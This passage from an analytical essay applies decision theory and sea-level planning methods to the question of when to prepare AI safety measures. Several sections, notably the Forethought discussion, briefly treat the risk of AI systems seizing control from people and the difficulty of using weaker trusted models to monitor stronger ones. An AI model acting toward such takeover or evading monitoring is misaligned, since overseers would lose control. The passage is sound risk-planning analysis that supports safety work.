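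Capping the losses makes the expected value finite, but the cap is hard to choose. Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. Valuing survival at 100 times yearly consumption gave a minimum of 1% of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 times gave 0.1%. The expected value rises without limit as the value placed on survival increases, so the answer depends on a number nobody knows. He accepted that the problem disappears when there is good reason to believe total damage is limited, for instance because a danger threatens only a small part of the economy.

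Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain dangers don't meet. He developed the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), using a simplified model to show that a fat tail produces the theorem's result only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. A society that followed the standard formula for risk aversion would also, absurdly, spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰.

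Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policy choice. If nothing can stop the very largest asteroids, the damage they would do is no reason to spend more on stopping smaller ones. So a catastrophe should count towards L only to the extent that having the safeguard sooner would make it less likely or less severe.

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) answered the earlier version of these objections. Weitzman cared less about the mathematics than about the underlying point that cost-benefit results depend heavily on how economists treat extremes. Nordhaus's own climate models used the risk-aversion formula he was now criticising. They also assumed that damage at very high temperatures followed the same simple curve as damage at low ones, though other curves that fit the low temperatures equally well can lead to much stricter policies. This is a good answer to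 anyone who trusts the standard models, but it doesn't establish that any particular danger has an unlimited expected cost.

Nordhaus proposed a practical test and illustrated it with building rules near an earthquake fault. The planner first works out how far from the fault people should build, considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year. She then repeats the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance levels off, she can stop. If it keeps growing, the extreme cases dominate the decision and there is no best distance.

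A planner can apply the same test to L. Suppose L is nine times E when she counts only outcomes with at least a 1% chance, 12 times E with a cut-off of 0.1%, and 12.5 times E with a cut-off of 0.01%. The best q falls from 10% to 7.7% and then 7.4%, so the deadline settles at around March 2028. If L instead rises from 9 to 99 and then 999 times E with the same cut-offs, q falls from 10% to 1% and then 0.1%, and the deadline keeps moving earlier. The rule then implies only that she should finish as soon as possible, and it can't help her divide money between several dangers if it gives that same answer for each.

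### The price of preparing early

People in AI policy often argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both outcomes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, developers could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulators could have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful in any case.

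But money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Rules written too early may also be bad. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups, and restrictions on open-source models can concentrate power in a few laboratories. Some rules could also hinder defensive uses of AI. These harms are spread thinly and appear slowly, and nobody can count the innovations that a rule discouraged. Sarma and colleagues therefore think people tend to give them too little weight compared with vivid disasters. They warn that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can defend every extra precaution by pointing to a catastrophe.

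The cost-ratio rule makes the argument for preparing early harder to abuse. Showing that preparing too late costs more than preparing too early justifies only some date before the median, not a particular one. Anyone who wants to prepare for the 1% date has to argue that preparing too late costs 99 times as much, and that the proposed measure would prevent the loss.

The rule also gives different dates for different measures against the same capability. In this invented example, each measure would prevent a loss of nine units for each month that it is ready after the capability arrives:

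| Measure (invented) | E | Best q | Ready by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team to test models for the capability | 0.09 | 1% | about March 2027 |
| Controls on who can use the models | 1 | 10% | June 2028 |
| Licensing of all developers | 3 | 25% | December 2029 |

This is consistent with Sarma and colleagues' recommendation to prioritize investments that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. An early testing team costs little and may pay for itself, whereas early licensing could hold back an industry for years.

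Cheap measures may not be enough, however. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, listed several that he had supported because they would be useful on any timeline, including independent testing of models and better security at AI companies. He wrote that if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, these measures would almost certainly fall short, and governments might want steps they would regret if it arrived later, such as extreme security inside laboratories and compulsory testing by outsiders before release. Anthropic would bear some of the cost of both steps, which is a reason to check his view of E against other people's.

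Clark added that such measures could provoke a backlash. Laboratories that find strict security too burdensome may later abandon it, and he saw the fight over SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, as a preview of how people might react to compulsory testing. If a laboratory gives up its security in 2029 and the capability arrives in 2030, starting early will not have helped. A planner should therefore consider both when a safeguard will be ready and how long people will tolerate it.

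False alarms are another drawback of preparing too early. Clark worried that people who dramatise a danger to get policymakers' attention will seem alarmist if it doesn't appear, and that the public will then take later warnings less seriously. Publicising a particular misuse might also give someone the idea. He offered no evidence of how much trust a false alarm destroys, but this loss is easy to include once someone has estimated it.

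Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner warns officials that the capability will arrive by December 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, the chance that they act on her next warning falls from 80% to 60%. If acting on that next warning would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, the false alarm costs $200 million. In the running example, the chance of a false alarm is 95%, so the expected cost of the first warning is $190 million.

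She can reduce this harm by giving officials the probability along with the date. If she tells them there is a 5% chance of arrival by December 2027, she won't be proved wrong if it hasn't arrived by then. She can also start with measures that don't depend on alarming anyone, such as a developer protecting its models against theft.

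## How much effort to put into early-arrival scenarios

A funder or a research community can prepare for several arrival dates, unlike a planner with a single safeguard to finish. It has to decide how much of its money to spend on measures that would help in 2028 and how much on measures that would help in the mid-2030s.

### Probability times difference

Extra effort aimed at a scenario is worth the probability of that scenario, p, times the difference the effort makes if the scenario comes about, m:

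value of extra effort = p × m

The usual name for m is leverage. In the running example, there is a 10% chance that the capability arrives by June 2028 and a 50% chance that it arrives after December 2032, if at all. (The example leaves out the dates in between to keep the arithmetic short.) Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra $1 million lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points in the early scenario and by 0.01 points in the late one. Weighted by how likely each scenario is, the reduction is 10% × 0.06 = 0.006 points if the money is aimed at the early scenario and 50% × 0.01 = 0.005 points if it is aimed at the late one. Since the late scenario is five times as likely, the next $1 million should go to the early one whenever its leverage is more than five times as high, as it is here, where it is six times as high.

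That advantage shrinks as spending on the early scenario grows, because the best projects get funded first. Suppose m is 6/x percentage points per $1 million, where x is everyone's total spending on the scenario in millions of dollars. If other people spend $100 million on the early scenario and $600 million on the late one, this formula gives the leverage figures above. The funder should put her first $20 million into the early scenario, which brings early spending to $120 million, a fifth of late spending. The next $1 million is then worth the same on either scenario. After that, she should spend five dollars on the late scenario for every dollar on the early one.

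| Funder's budget (invented) | To the early scenario | To the late scenario | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | None | 100% |
| $80 million | $30 million | $50 million | 38% |
| $200 million | $50 million | $150 million | 25% |
| $500 million | $100 million | $400 million | 20% |

So a small funder can be right to spend its whole budget on a scenario with a 10% chance of happening, while a large funder that did the same would waste much of its money.

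Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave an early version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He held that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the risks later.

### Forethought's three dates

Estimating m is the hard part. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves out how likely each date is.

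In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, and one of the current leading American companies reaches the forecast capabilities first. They then improve very fast, so people have little time to use AI for safety work. By 2035, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and China may be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

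Effort can lower the chance that AI systems seize control from people, or it can improve the future that follows if they don't. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and K the value of the future without one, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. If effort raises these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the gain is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

This expression comes from the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, with the symbols simplified. Lowering the takeover risk is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good, and improving that future is worth more if a takeover is unlikely.

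MacAskill and Taylor think there is probably more takeover risk to remove in the 2027 scenario. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, and if capabilities rise quickly, developers will find it harder to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. But today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to make safe, and an early arrival is more likely to involve such models.

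A later arrival gives safety work more time to grow. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. Funders might also be able to pay for thousands of AI researchers. But governments and other institutions would also have more time to act, so any one funder could add less.

The two each estimated K₀ by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and none of the problems in the rows above.

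| Probability | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
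| Society reflects well and different value systems reach good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Forethought's note gives 0.14 as the product of Taylor's four figures for 2045, but they multiply to 0.16, so her estimate for 2045 is slightly better than the note suggests. Taylor's products are roughly four to five times MacAskill's, so the two disagree widely on how good the future is likely to be. But only the ratio between dates matters for dividing effort, and both rate 2035 highest. They worry most about a small group seizing power if AI arrives early, and about the influence of authoritarian governments if it arrives late.

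On these figures, work to prevent takeover has to remove roughly 30% (Taylor) or 55% (MacAskill) more risk in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one to be equally valuable. This changes the answer in the running example. If the late scenario resembles 2035 and the catastrophe is a takeover, the early scenario needs 6.5 to 7.8 times the leverage, so six times is no longer enough.

That adjustment alone is not a good enough reason to move much money. MacAskill and Taylor write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Their more durable point is that saving a future is worth more if that future is likely to go well.

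One analysis concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. It recommends that people who already know the field and can start at once plan for the early end of that range, and that funders plan for dates closer to 2035. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, it tentatively recommends planning for dates more than ten years away.

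### Broad planning or a focus on early arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, also published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning across the full range of credible arrival dates. He illustrates this with one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, which gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next and 37% later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the forecast.

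Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that specialists in AI risk already do this, and that some may have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything people are working on.

A commenter on the essay agrees with much of this but argues that most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter's reasons are that early-arrival scenarios are more neglected, riskier and easier to target because less will have changed, and that people think more clearly about near, concrete situations. The commenter also argues that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late dates transfers less well.

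Much of the disagreement comes from the forecasts. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so an extra dollar aimed at that period has to do four times as much good as one aimed at later dates. The reply puts the full automation of AI research at 50% within five years, so the early dollar only has to do as much good as the later one. Transformative AI would probably come after automated research, so the real disagreement is smaller than the gap between these figures.

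The claim about transfer matters a lot if it is right. Suppose that in the running example, money aimed at the early scenario does half as much good in the late scenario as money aimed there directly, while money aimed at the late scenario does no good in the early one. The early scenario then needs only 2.5 times the leverage instead of five. Forethought gives some support for such transfer, since research aimed at early dates also builds up a group of researchers who can move on to other problems.

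Some safety measures are easier to target at early-arrival scenarios than at later ones. Security rules can be written for the companies that lead today, but other companies, perhaps Chinese ones, may lead by 2035. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, and concludes that plans for later dates should rely less on who holds power now. Some plans, such as training researchers, never relied on that much.

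Delaney's *What timelines to act on* weighs a similar list of arguments and tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of the arrival forecast, which is around the summer of 2030 in the running example. This suggestion is compatible with finishing a safeguard by the 5% date in December 2027, because Delaney is choosing where a community should centre its effort, while a safeguard has to be ready before the danger arrives. He calls his answer very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh the effect they would have at every possible arrival date.

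### Does the neglect last?

The advice to work on early scenarios stops being good if enough people follow it. In the running example, another $20 million spent on the early scenario, by anyone, would eliminate its advantage. Cotton-Barratt thought when he wrote *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people might be investing too little in early AI, even though it was relatively unlikely. By 2026, Ord was seeing many more appeals for work on very early dates than on late ones.

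Early-arrival scenarios would remain somewhat neglected even if everyone were keen to work on them, because people who join the field in 2031 can't help with a capability that arrives in 2028. Suppose the early arrival is in June 2028, the late one is in December 2034, and the field's yearly effort grows by 10% to 25% each year. Between December 2026 and the arrival, the late scenario would receive roughly seven to twelve times as much work as the early one.

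But work done before December 2026 counts in both scenarios. If the field has always grown at those rates, total effort in the late scenario is only about two to four times that in the early one. If leverage is inversely proportional to total effort, work on the early scenario has only about two to four times the leverage, less than the factor of five required in the running example. The case for work on the early scenario is therefore stronger if research on older models has lost most of its value.

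A funder would also need to know how the safety community now divides its effort between possible arrival dates, which Delaney suggests someone analyse. Formal models also lack this information. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* finds that, with a median AGI date of 2030, the best spending schedule beats a constant one by 12% to 39%, depending on how hard the problem is. With a median of 2050, the gain is at most 12%. The model supports spending faster, but one of its stated weaknesses is that it represents other people's research poorly, and how neglected a scenario is depends on that research.

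### Is there enough time to matter?

If advanced AI arrives early, the danger may be so great that a little more effort can't prevent catastrophe. Delaney argues that the right focus depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is overall. Someone who thinks it is unlikely may expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should concentrate on that case. Someone who thinks it is very likely may expect it to be avoidable only if AI arrives late, and should concentrate on late arrival instead.

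An S-shaped curve can represent both views. If s is the chance that things go well, a small improvement in preparation raises it in proportion to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.05 when s is either 5% or 95%. Preparing for an early arrival therefore does about five times as much good as preparing for a late one if their chances of going well are 50% and 95%, but only about a fifth as much if the chances are 5% and 50%. High risk is a reason to work on a scenario only when preparation can still change the outcome.

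Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than money if AI arrives early, because new projects can't make good use of tens of billions of dollars until they have trained staff. In the running example, an experienced researcher who starts in December 2026 has 18 months to work before June 2028, while a newcomer who first needs a year of training has six.

The analysis so far takes the arrival dates as given, but some people want to change them. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, says he thinks AI far beyond human ability could arrive within two to three years. He wants to slow development now and pursue a much broader range of safety research. A slowdown lowers p for the early scenario, which makes research that takes longer more worthwhile.

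### Projects that take years

Founding a research field, building an organisation or completing a doctorate does little good if transformative AI arrives next year. Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have much effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives by then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for early arrival, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

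The discount is larger with an earlier forecast. In the running example, a book begun in December 2026 would have its effect in December 2031, and the capability has about a 42% chance of arriving by then. The book keeps 58% of its value, so it has to be 1.7 times as good as a project that takes effect immediately. At even odds of arrival within five years, as in the reply to Ord, it would have to be twice as good. Only an exceptional project can be that much better. Ord's own examples are exceptional. Giving What We Can, the charity he founded with MacAskill in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. The success of such projects was less certain at the start than it seems in hindsight.

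Unfinished work may also keep some value. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people can hand incomplete research to AI systems, which could then finish it far faster. He means theory that humans might need decades to make practical. Nikola Jurkovic replied that this works only if whoever directs the AI researchers thinks the topic worth pursuing, so its supporters need to win credibility first. Another commenter estimated that early arrival would still cut such research to about a tenth of its usefulness. If the book kept a tenth of its value after an early arrival, its overall value would rise only from 58% to about 62%. For theory that nobody expects to finish in time, that tenth could be most of the value.

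Delaney notes that some plans, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end, so they can't wait until it is clear that AI will arrive late. A field that needs ten years to mature has to start in 2026 to be ready in 2036. He agrees, though, that people can move from early-arrival work to late-arrival work more easily than the other way round. He suggests that people specialise even if they all believe the same forecast, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts preparing for very early arrival and high-school students for later arrival.

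## Setting a high-end case from lines of evidence, as sea-level planners do

Most of the methods so far need a probability of early arrival. Coastal engineers often have no trustworthy probability for very high sea levels, but they still have to decide how high to build a wall. They have therefore developed a way to choose a severe case from the physical evidence, adding up one contribution to sea-level rise at a time, without claiming to know how likely the total is.

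### Why the tail of sea-level rise is uncertain

Much of the uncertainty about extreme sea-level rise comes from Antarctica. Parts of its ice sheet rest on ground below sea level that slopes down towards the interior, and floating ice shelves hold this ice back. If a shelf breaks up, the edge of the ice can retreat onto deeper ground, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster, which causes further retreat. Losing a shelf may also expose ice cliffs so tall that they collapse one after another.

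*Framework for High-End Estimates of Sea Level Rise for Stakeholder Applications* (Stammer, van de Wal and colleagues) explains why scientists can't yet attach reliable probabilities to these processes. They have few measurements of how fast ice melts from below, and the records are too short to separate a long-term trend from natural swings in ocean temperature. Sea level was six to nine metres higher in a warm period about 120,000 years ago, but how far that evidence applies today is unclear. The physics is also incomplete. One study put Antarctica's contribution by 2100 at either 0.1 or 0.39 metres under the same emissions, depending on how the modellers treated melting near the point where the ice begins to float.

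The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dealt with this in its 2013 report by giving only a central range. Under high emissions, it expected sea level to rise 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100, with a probability of at least 66%. It had only medium confidence that any further rise from Antarctica would be no more than several tenths of a metre. That left up to a third of the probability outside the range, with little guidance on those outcomes for someone designing a port or a nuclear plant.

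Some researchers estimate the higher percentiles by fitting a curve to the IPCC's range. Hinkel and colleagues object that there is no physical reason for the curve to keep its shape in the tails. They also point out that these percentiles depend on an emissions scenario. Nobody knows how likely the high-emissions scenario is, so its 95th percentile can't be read as a 5% chance of a higher sea. It may not be the worst scenario either, since one study gave a 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed that scenario's.

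### Adding contributions in order of confidence

Stammer and colleagues propose building the severe case in steps. A planner chooses a period and an emissions scenario and starts with the range climate models give for them. She then divides the possible rise above that range into bands a few tens of centimetres wide. For each band, scientists set out the evidence that the sea could rise that far and say how confident they are in it. The evidence may come from models, the geological record, physical limits or expert judgement.

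The evidence gets weaker with each higher band, and the planner decides how high to go. A very risk-averse planner includes bands that rest on weak evidence, while one who can easily raise a sea wall later may stay within the model range. Stammer and colleagues expect the designer of a coastal nuclear plant and the owner of a farm near the shore to choose very different limits from the same evidence.

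The planner can also start with an impossibly high figure, the sea-level rise if all the ice on land melted, and lower it by considering how much energy could reach the ice and how quickly the ice could move. The range that remains plausible depends on the period. Over the next 10 to 50 years, the ice sheets may lose more ice than expected, but scientists don't foresee the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Over 100 years, large losses from West Antarctica become a reason to raise the estimate, and over 200 years or more, so does ice loss from East Antarctica.

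The US Army Corps of Engineers made a similar choice after the Mississippi flood of 1927, long before this framework existed. It designed for the greatest flood with "a reasonable probability of occurrence" and rejected a larger "maximum possible flood" because the sequence of weather needed to produce that flood was highly implausible.

### Matching the case to the decision

Hinkel and colleagues say that the information a decision needs depends on how far ahead the decision reaches and how much uncertainty the user will accept. A cost-benefit analysis may favour a dike that withstands a flood expected once in 1,000 years, but people who accept little uncertainty may still find the damage from a once-in-10,000-years flood unacceptable.

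A probability distribution suits short-term decisions by people who can tolerate uncertainty, such as how much sand to add to an eroding beach. Hinkel and colleagues think scientists can produce a reliable distribution only for the years up to some point between 2030 and 2050, because until then the sea rises by similar amounts under low and high emissions. Even for those years, scientists can't produce a reliable one for places where earthquakes or groundwater pumping could move the land unpredictably.

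For longer decisions, planners need high-end scenarios. They can use these in robust decision making, which looks for plans that do reasonably well across many futures, and can add learning scenarios, which estimate what people will know about sea level by a later date. Hinkel and colleagues match the strength of the evidence to the user's tolerance:

| Uncertainty tolerance | Weakest evidence the user considers | Range used |
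|---|---|---|
| High | The IPCC's central ranges (medium confidence) | 17th to 83rd percentile |
| Medium | Studies that use expert judgement about the ice sheets (low confidence) | 5th to 95th percentile |
| Low | Studies that rely on one disputed Antarctic model (very low confidence) | 5th to 95th percentile |

The least tolerant users would ideally have an upper bound, a level that the sea cannot exceed. Hinkel and colleagues conclude that nobody can set one unambiguously. A 2008 study called a rise of more than two metres by 2100 "physically untenable" because it didn't fit what scientists then understood about ice, but such a rise would not violate the conservation of mass or energy. A rise of 80 metres by 2100 is impossible because there isn't enough ice on land, but that limit is too high to help someone design a sea wall.

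The physical limit in Stammer and colleagues' framework is therefore a judgement about plausibility, and it can change as scientists learn more. A planner who treats it as a guarantee will be too confident that her sea wall is high enough.

### How high the high-end figures are

van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues (2022), in *A High-End Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners*, put numbers on the framework. They included a contribution only if scientists understood the processes well enough, could turn that understanding into an amount of sea-level rise, and had evidence that the amount was in the upper tail. The table gives their high-end estimates in metres by 2100 for two levels of global warming.

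| Contribution | 2°C of warming | 5°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of warmer seawater | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Glaciers | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Greenland | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Antarctica | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Changes in water stored on land | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total if all are high together | 0.86 | 1.55 |
| Total if they vary independently | 0.72 | 1.27 |

The high-end estimate for seawater expansion and glaciers is the model average plus two standard deviations. For Greenland at 5°C of warming, it is double the model estimate, because the models miss possible changes in atmospheric circulation. For Antarctica, it is the upper range of several studies, and it assumes that the largest ice shelves will not break up early enough to affect the total much before 2100.

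The two totals differ because it is unlikely that independent contributions will all be extreme at once. If mᵢ is the middle estimate for contribution i and hᵢ is its high-end estimate, then

total if all are high together = Σ hᵢ

total if independent = Σ mᵢ + √[Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²]

Neither assumption is realistic, because global warming affects every contribution, but the winds around Greenland have little to do with melting beneath Antarctic ice. Van de Wal and colleagues let users choose a point between the totals according to how risk-averse they are, or take the average, which is about 1.4 metres for 5°C of warming. They give no percentile for any of these figures and say only that such a rise is unlikely.

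*Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues, 2024) combines four of the IPCC's projections, two that rely on well-understood processes and two that include poorly understood ones. Under high emissions, the chance of a rise above one metre by 2100 ranges from 2% to 51% across the four projections. In the combined projection, the chance is 16% and the 95th percentile is 1.9 metres.

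To combine the projections, they used the better-understood ones for the middle of the distribution and gave increasing weight to the most extreme projection towards the ends. At each percentile p, the combined rise F is

F(p) = w(p) × M(p) + [1 − w(p)] × B(p)

where M is the average of the two better-understood projections and B is the most extreme of all four. The weight w is 1 from the 17th to the 83rd percentile and then falls steadily to zero at either end. At the 95th percentile, it is 0.05/0.17, or 29%, so the extreme projection of 2.3 metres gets 71% of the weight. Grandey and colleagues also considered a triangular weighting, which would start shifting weight to the extremes at the median. This would have raised the 95th percentile to about 2.2 metres. The percentile therefore depends on a judgement about weights as well as on the ice.

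High-end figures for the same year can look alike but mean different things:

| Source | Rise by 2100 with high emissions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| van de Wal and colleagues | 1.6 metres | Unlikely, with no percentile |
| IPCC, 2021 | 1.6 metres | 83rd percentile of the most extreme projection |
| Grandey and colleagues | 1.9 metres | 95th percentile of the combined forecast |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.3 metres | 95th percentile of the most extreme projection |

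The 5% chance that sea-level rise exceeds 1.9 metres applies only if emissions are high. Horton and Grandey, in *Sea-level rise*, put the chance of reaching that level below 0.2% if warming stays well below 2°C. If we give the high-emissions scenario an invented 10% chance and assume warming otherwise stays well below 2°C, the overall chance is at most 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or about 0.7%. In that case, a planner who read 1.9 metres as an unconditional 95th percentile would overstate the chance of exceeding it about sevenfold.

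### California's extreme scenario

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which Antarctic ice shelves break up early and tall ice cliffs then collapse. It projected much more sea-level rise than other ice-sheet models, and there were hardly any observations to test it against. The following year, scientists advising the state of California reported new evidence that extreme sea-level rise was possible.

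The California Ocean Protection Council's draft *State of California Sea-Level Rise Guidance* (2017) replaced the state's older scenarios, which had no probabilities, with probabilistic projections. It also added an extreme scenario called H++, because the projections might understate the chance of losing the West Antarctic ice sheet. The probability of H++ was unknown, but the Council wanted planners to consider it for high-stakes, long-term decisions. The state included H++ in its 2018 guidance.

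The 2024 guidance dropped H++. The California Ocean Protection Council (2024) explained that it was much higher than the best available science suggested, and in a separate list of answers called it "no longer physically plausible". The California Ocean Science Trust (2023), which worked on the update, had been more cautious, saying that the IPCC's 2021 report had made such extreme projections "less plausible". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because scientists can't set an unambiguous upper bound and still don't know how fast Antarctic cliffs would collapse. Van de Wal and colleagues warn that models that limit the collapse to rates seen in Greenland may be too conservative.

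California still asks planners to prepare for much more than the most likely rise. *Sea Level Rise in California* (Grenier and Sencan) reports that the draft of the new guidance recommended preparing for 3.1 to 6.6 feet (0.9 to 2 metres) by 2100 if high emissions continued. According to the Surfrider Foundation, a campaign group, the guidance recommends the high scenario for long-lived projects that can't tolerate flooding. The Council says its recommendations are as precautionary as those of 2018.

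Changing the extreme scenario still caused problems. CSAC, California's association of counties, complained in its bulletin *Public Comment Period Open for Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) that H++ had caused "considerable challenges" for coastal planning. Van de Wal and colleagues cite the 2017 science report as an example of overreliance on single studies. They describe a "whiplash effect", in which planners lose credibility each time a new paper contradicts the projections they have adopted. Stammer and colleagues likewise argue that new papers of this kind should not guide planning on their own, and certainly not investment. They add that many local and state governments received such projections with too little explanation of what they meant.

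London had used an extreme scenario with less disruption. Planners for the Thames Estuary, who coined the name H++, at first allowed for water levels up to 4.2 metres higher by 2100, including storm surges. In 2009 they cut this to 2.7 metres after reviewing the evidence on Greenland and West Antarctica. The revision did little harm because they had used H++ to decide which drastic measures to keep available, while planning actively for a smaller rise. If they had already built for 4.2 metres, they couldn't have recovered the money.

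In its 2017 draft, California told planners to build the capacity to adapt into their projects and promised an update at least every five years. But it also asked them to adopt the higher estimates for early-stage projects where possible, which is hard to undo after construction. An extreme scenario based on disputed evidence is safest as a test of whether a plan could cope, and is a much weaker basis for deciding what to build.

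### Applying the steps to AI

Someone planning AI safety measures can build a high-end scenario in the same way. Most sea-level estimates give a height for a fixed year, whereas this planner needs the date when AI could reach a given capability. But Stammer and colleagues note that coastal planners can also ask when the sea will reach a given level.

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the dangerous capability in the running example requires 1,000 times the effective compute of the best model in December 2026. Effective compute is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, and the table shows how many each contribution adds per year.

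| Contribution (invented) | Middle estimate | High-end estimate | Possible evidence for the high-end estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing | 0.3 | 0.5 | Chip orders and data centres under construction | Medium |
| Better algorithms | 0.2 | 0.5 | Past falls in the computing needed for a given test score | Low |
| Extra speed from AI-assisted research | 0 | 1.0 | Measurements at one company | Very low |

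The middle estimates add up to half a tenfold increase per year, so the capability arrives after six years, in December 2032. This is the median of the invented forecast. The planner then replaces the middle estimates with the high-end ones, starting with the best-supported:

| High-end estimates included (invented) | Tenfold increases per year | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | December 2032 |
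| Computing | 0.7 | March 2031 |
| Computing and algorithms | 1.0 | December 2029 |
| All three | 2.0 | June 2028 |

If the three contributions vary independently, the formula for sea level gives a pace of 0.5 + √(0.2² + 0.3² + 1.0²), or about 1.56 tenfold increases per year, which puts the date at November 2028. The June date is probably the better high-end case because the contributions are linked. More computing lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. But the contributions also limit each other somewhat, because a company can't use the same chips to train a new model and run AI researchers at the same time.

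The invented forecast also gives a 10% chance to June 2028, but this doesn't make the high-end scenario 10% likely. The planner built the scenario without probabilities, and would have got a different date if she had admitted different evidence. She also has to avoid double counting. If AI systems helped find some of the recent improvements in algorithms, the second contribution already includes their help, and the third should include only the extra speed.

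The date depends mostly on whether she includes AI-assisted research, which makes it 18 months earlier. The evidence for this contribution is like the evidence for ice-cliff collapse as it stood in 2016. It rests mainly on METR's findings at Anthropic, which are very uncertain and hard for outsiders to check. Under van de Wal and colleagues' requirements, a planner might have to leave the contribution out, but under Hinkel and colleagues' approach, a planner with a low tolerance for uncertainty would include it.

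The case for including it is stronger for a dangerous capability. Van de Wal and colleagues describe how leaving out a process that scientists don't understand can mislead planners. The IPCC's 2007 projections gave no values beyond their central range, and its 2013 projections did not model rapid ice loss directly. The IPCC disclosed these omissions, but planners could still assume that the scenarios covered every major uncertainty. An AI planner who stopped at December 2029 would risk the same misunderstanding. She can show both dates with the confidence behind each, and decide which emergency measures must be available by June 2028.

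Under this method, one surprising benchmark score shouldn't change the high-end case, just as one ice-sheet model shouldn't change the design of a sea wall. Several results count as separate lines of evidence only if they come from different data.

### Where the comparison fails

AI has no agreed physical bound that matters over the next few years. Chip factories and power supplies limit how much computing power companies can add by June 2028, so a planner can set a rough ceiling on the first contribution. But nobody knows how much more efficient algorithms could become, or how far AI could speed up research. The laws of physics limit how much a computer can calculate with a given amount of energy, but today's chips are so far from this limit that it is as little use to an AI planner as the 80-metre limit is to a sea-level planner. An AI planner who adds contributions therefore has to stop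 adding them where the evidence becomes too weak for her purpose, and she has no firm ceiling above that point.

AI developers also react to forecasts, unlike ice sheets. People's behaviour does affect sea level through emissions, and Hinkel and colleagues cite an argument that expert judgement is less reliable when human behaviour affects the outcome than it is for earthquakes or dam failures. But emissions make little difference to sea level over the next two decades, whereas one AI company's decision can change the pace of AI progress within months.

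Sea-level scientists make a separate estimate for each emissions scenario, and AI planners can do the same for developers' behaviour. In the invented example, the high-end date is June 2028 if companies use AI to speed up their research as much as they can, and December 2029 if they all agree not to and keep the agreement. A government that cannot check whether companies are keeping such an agreement should prepare for the earlier date.

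## Choosing across scenarios without probabilities

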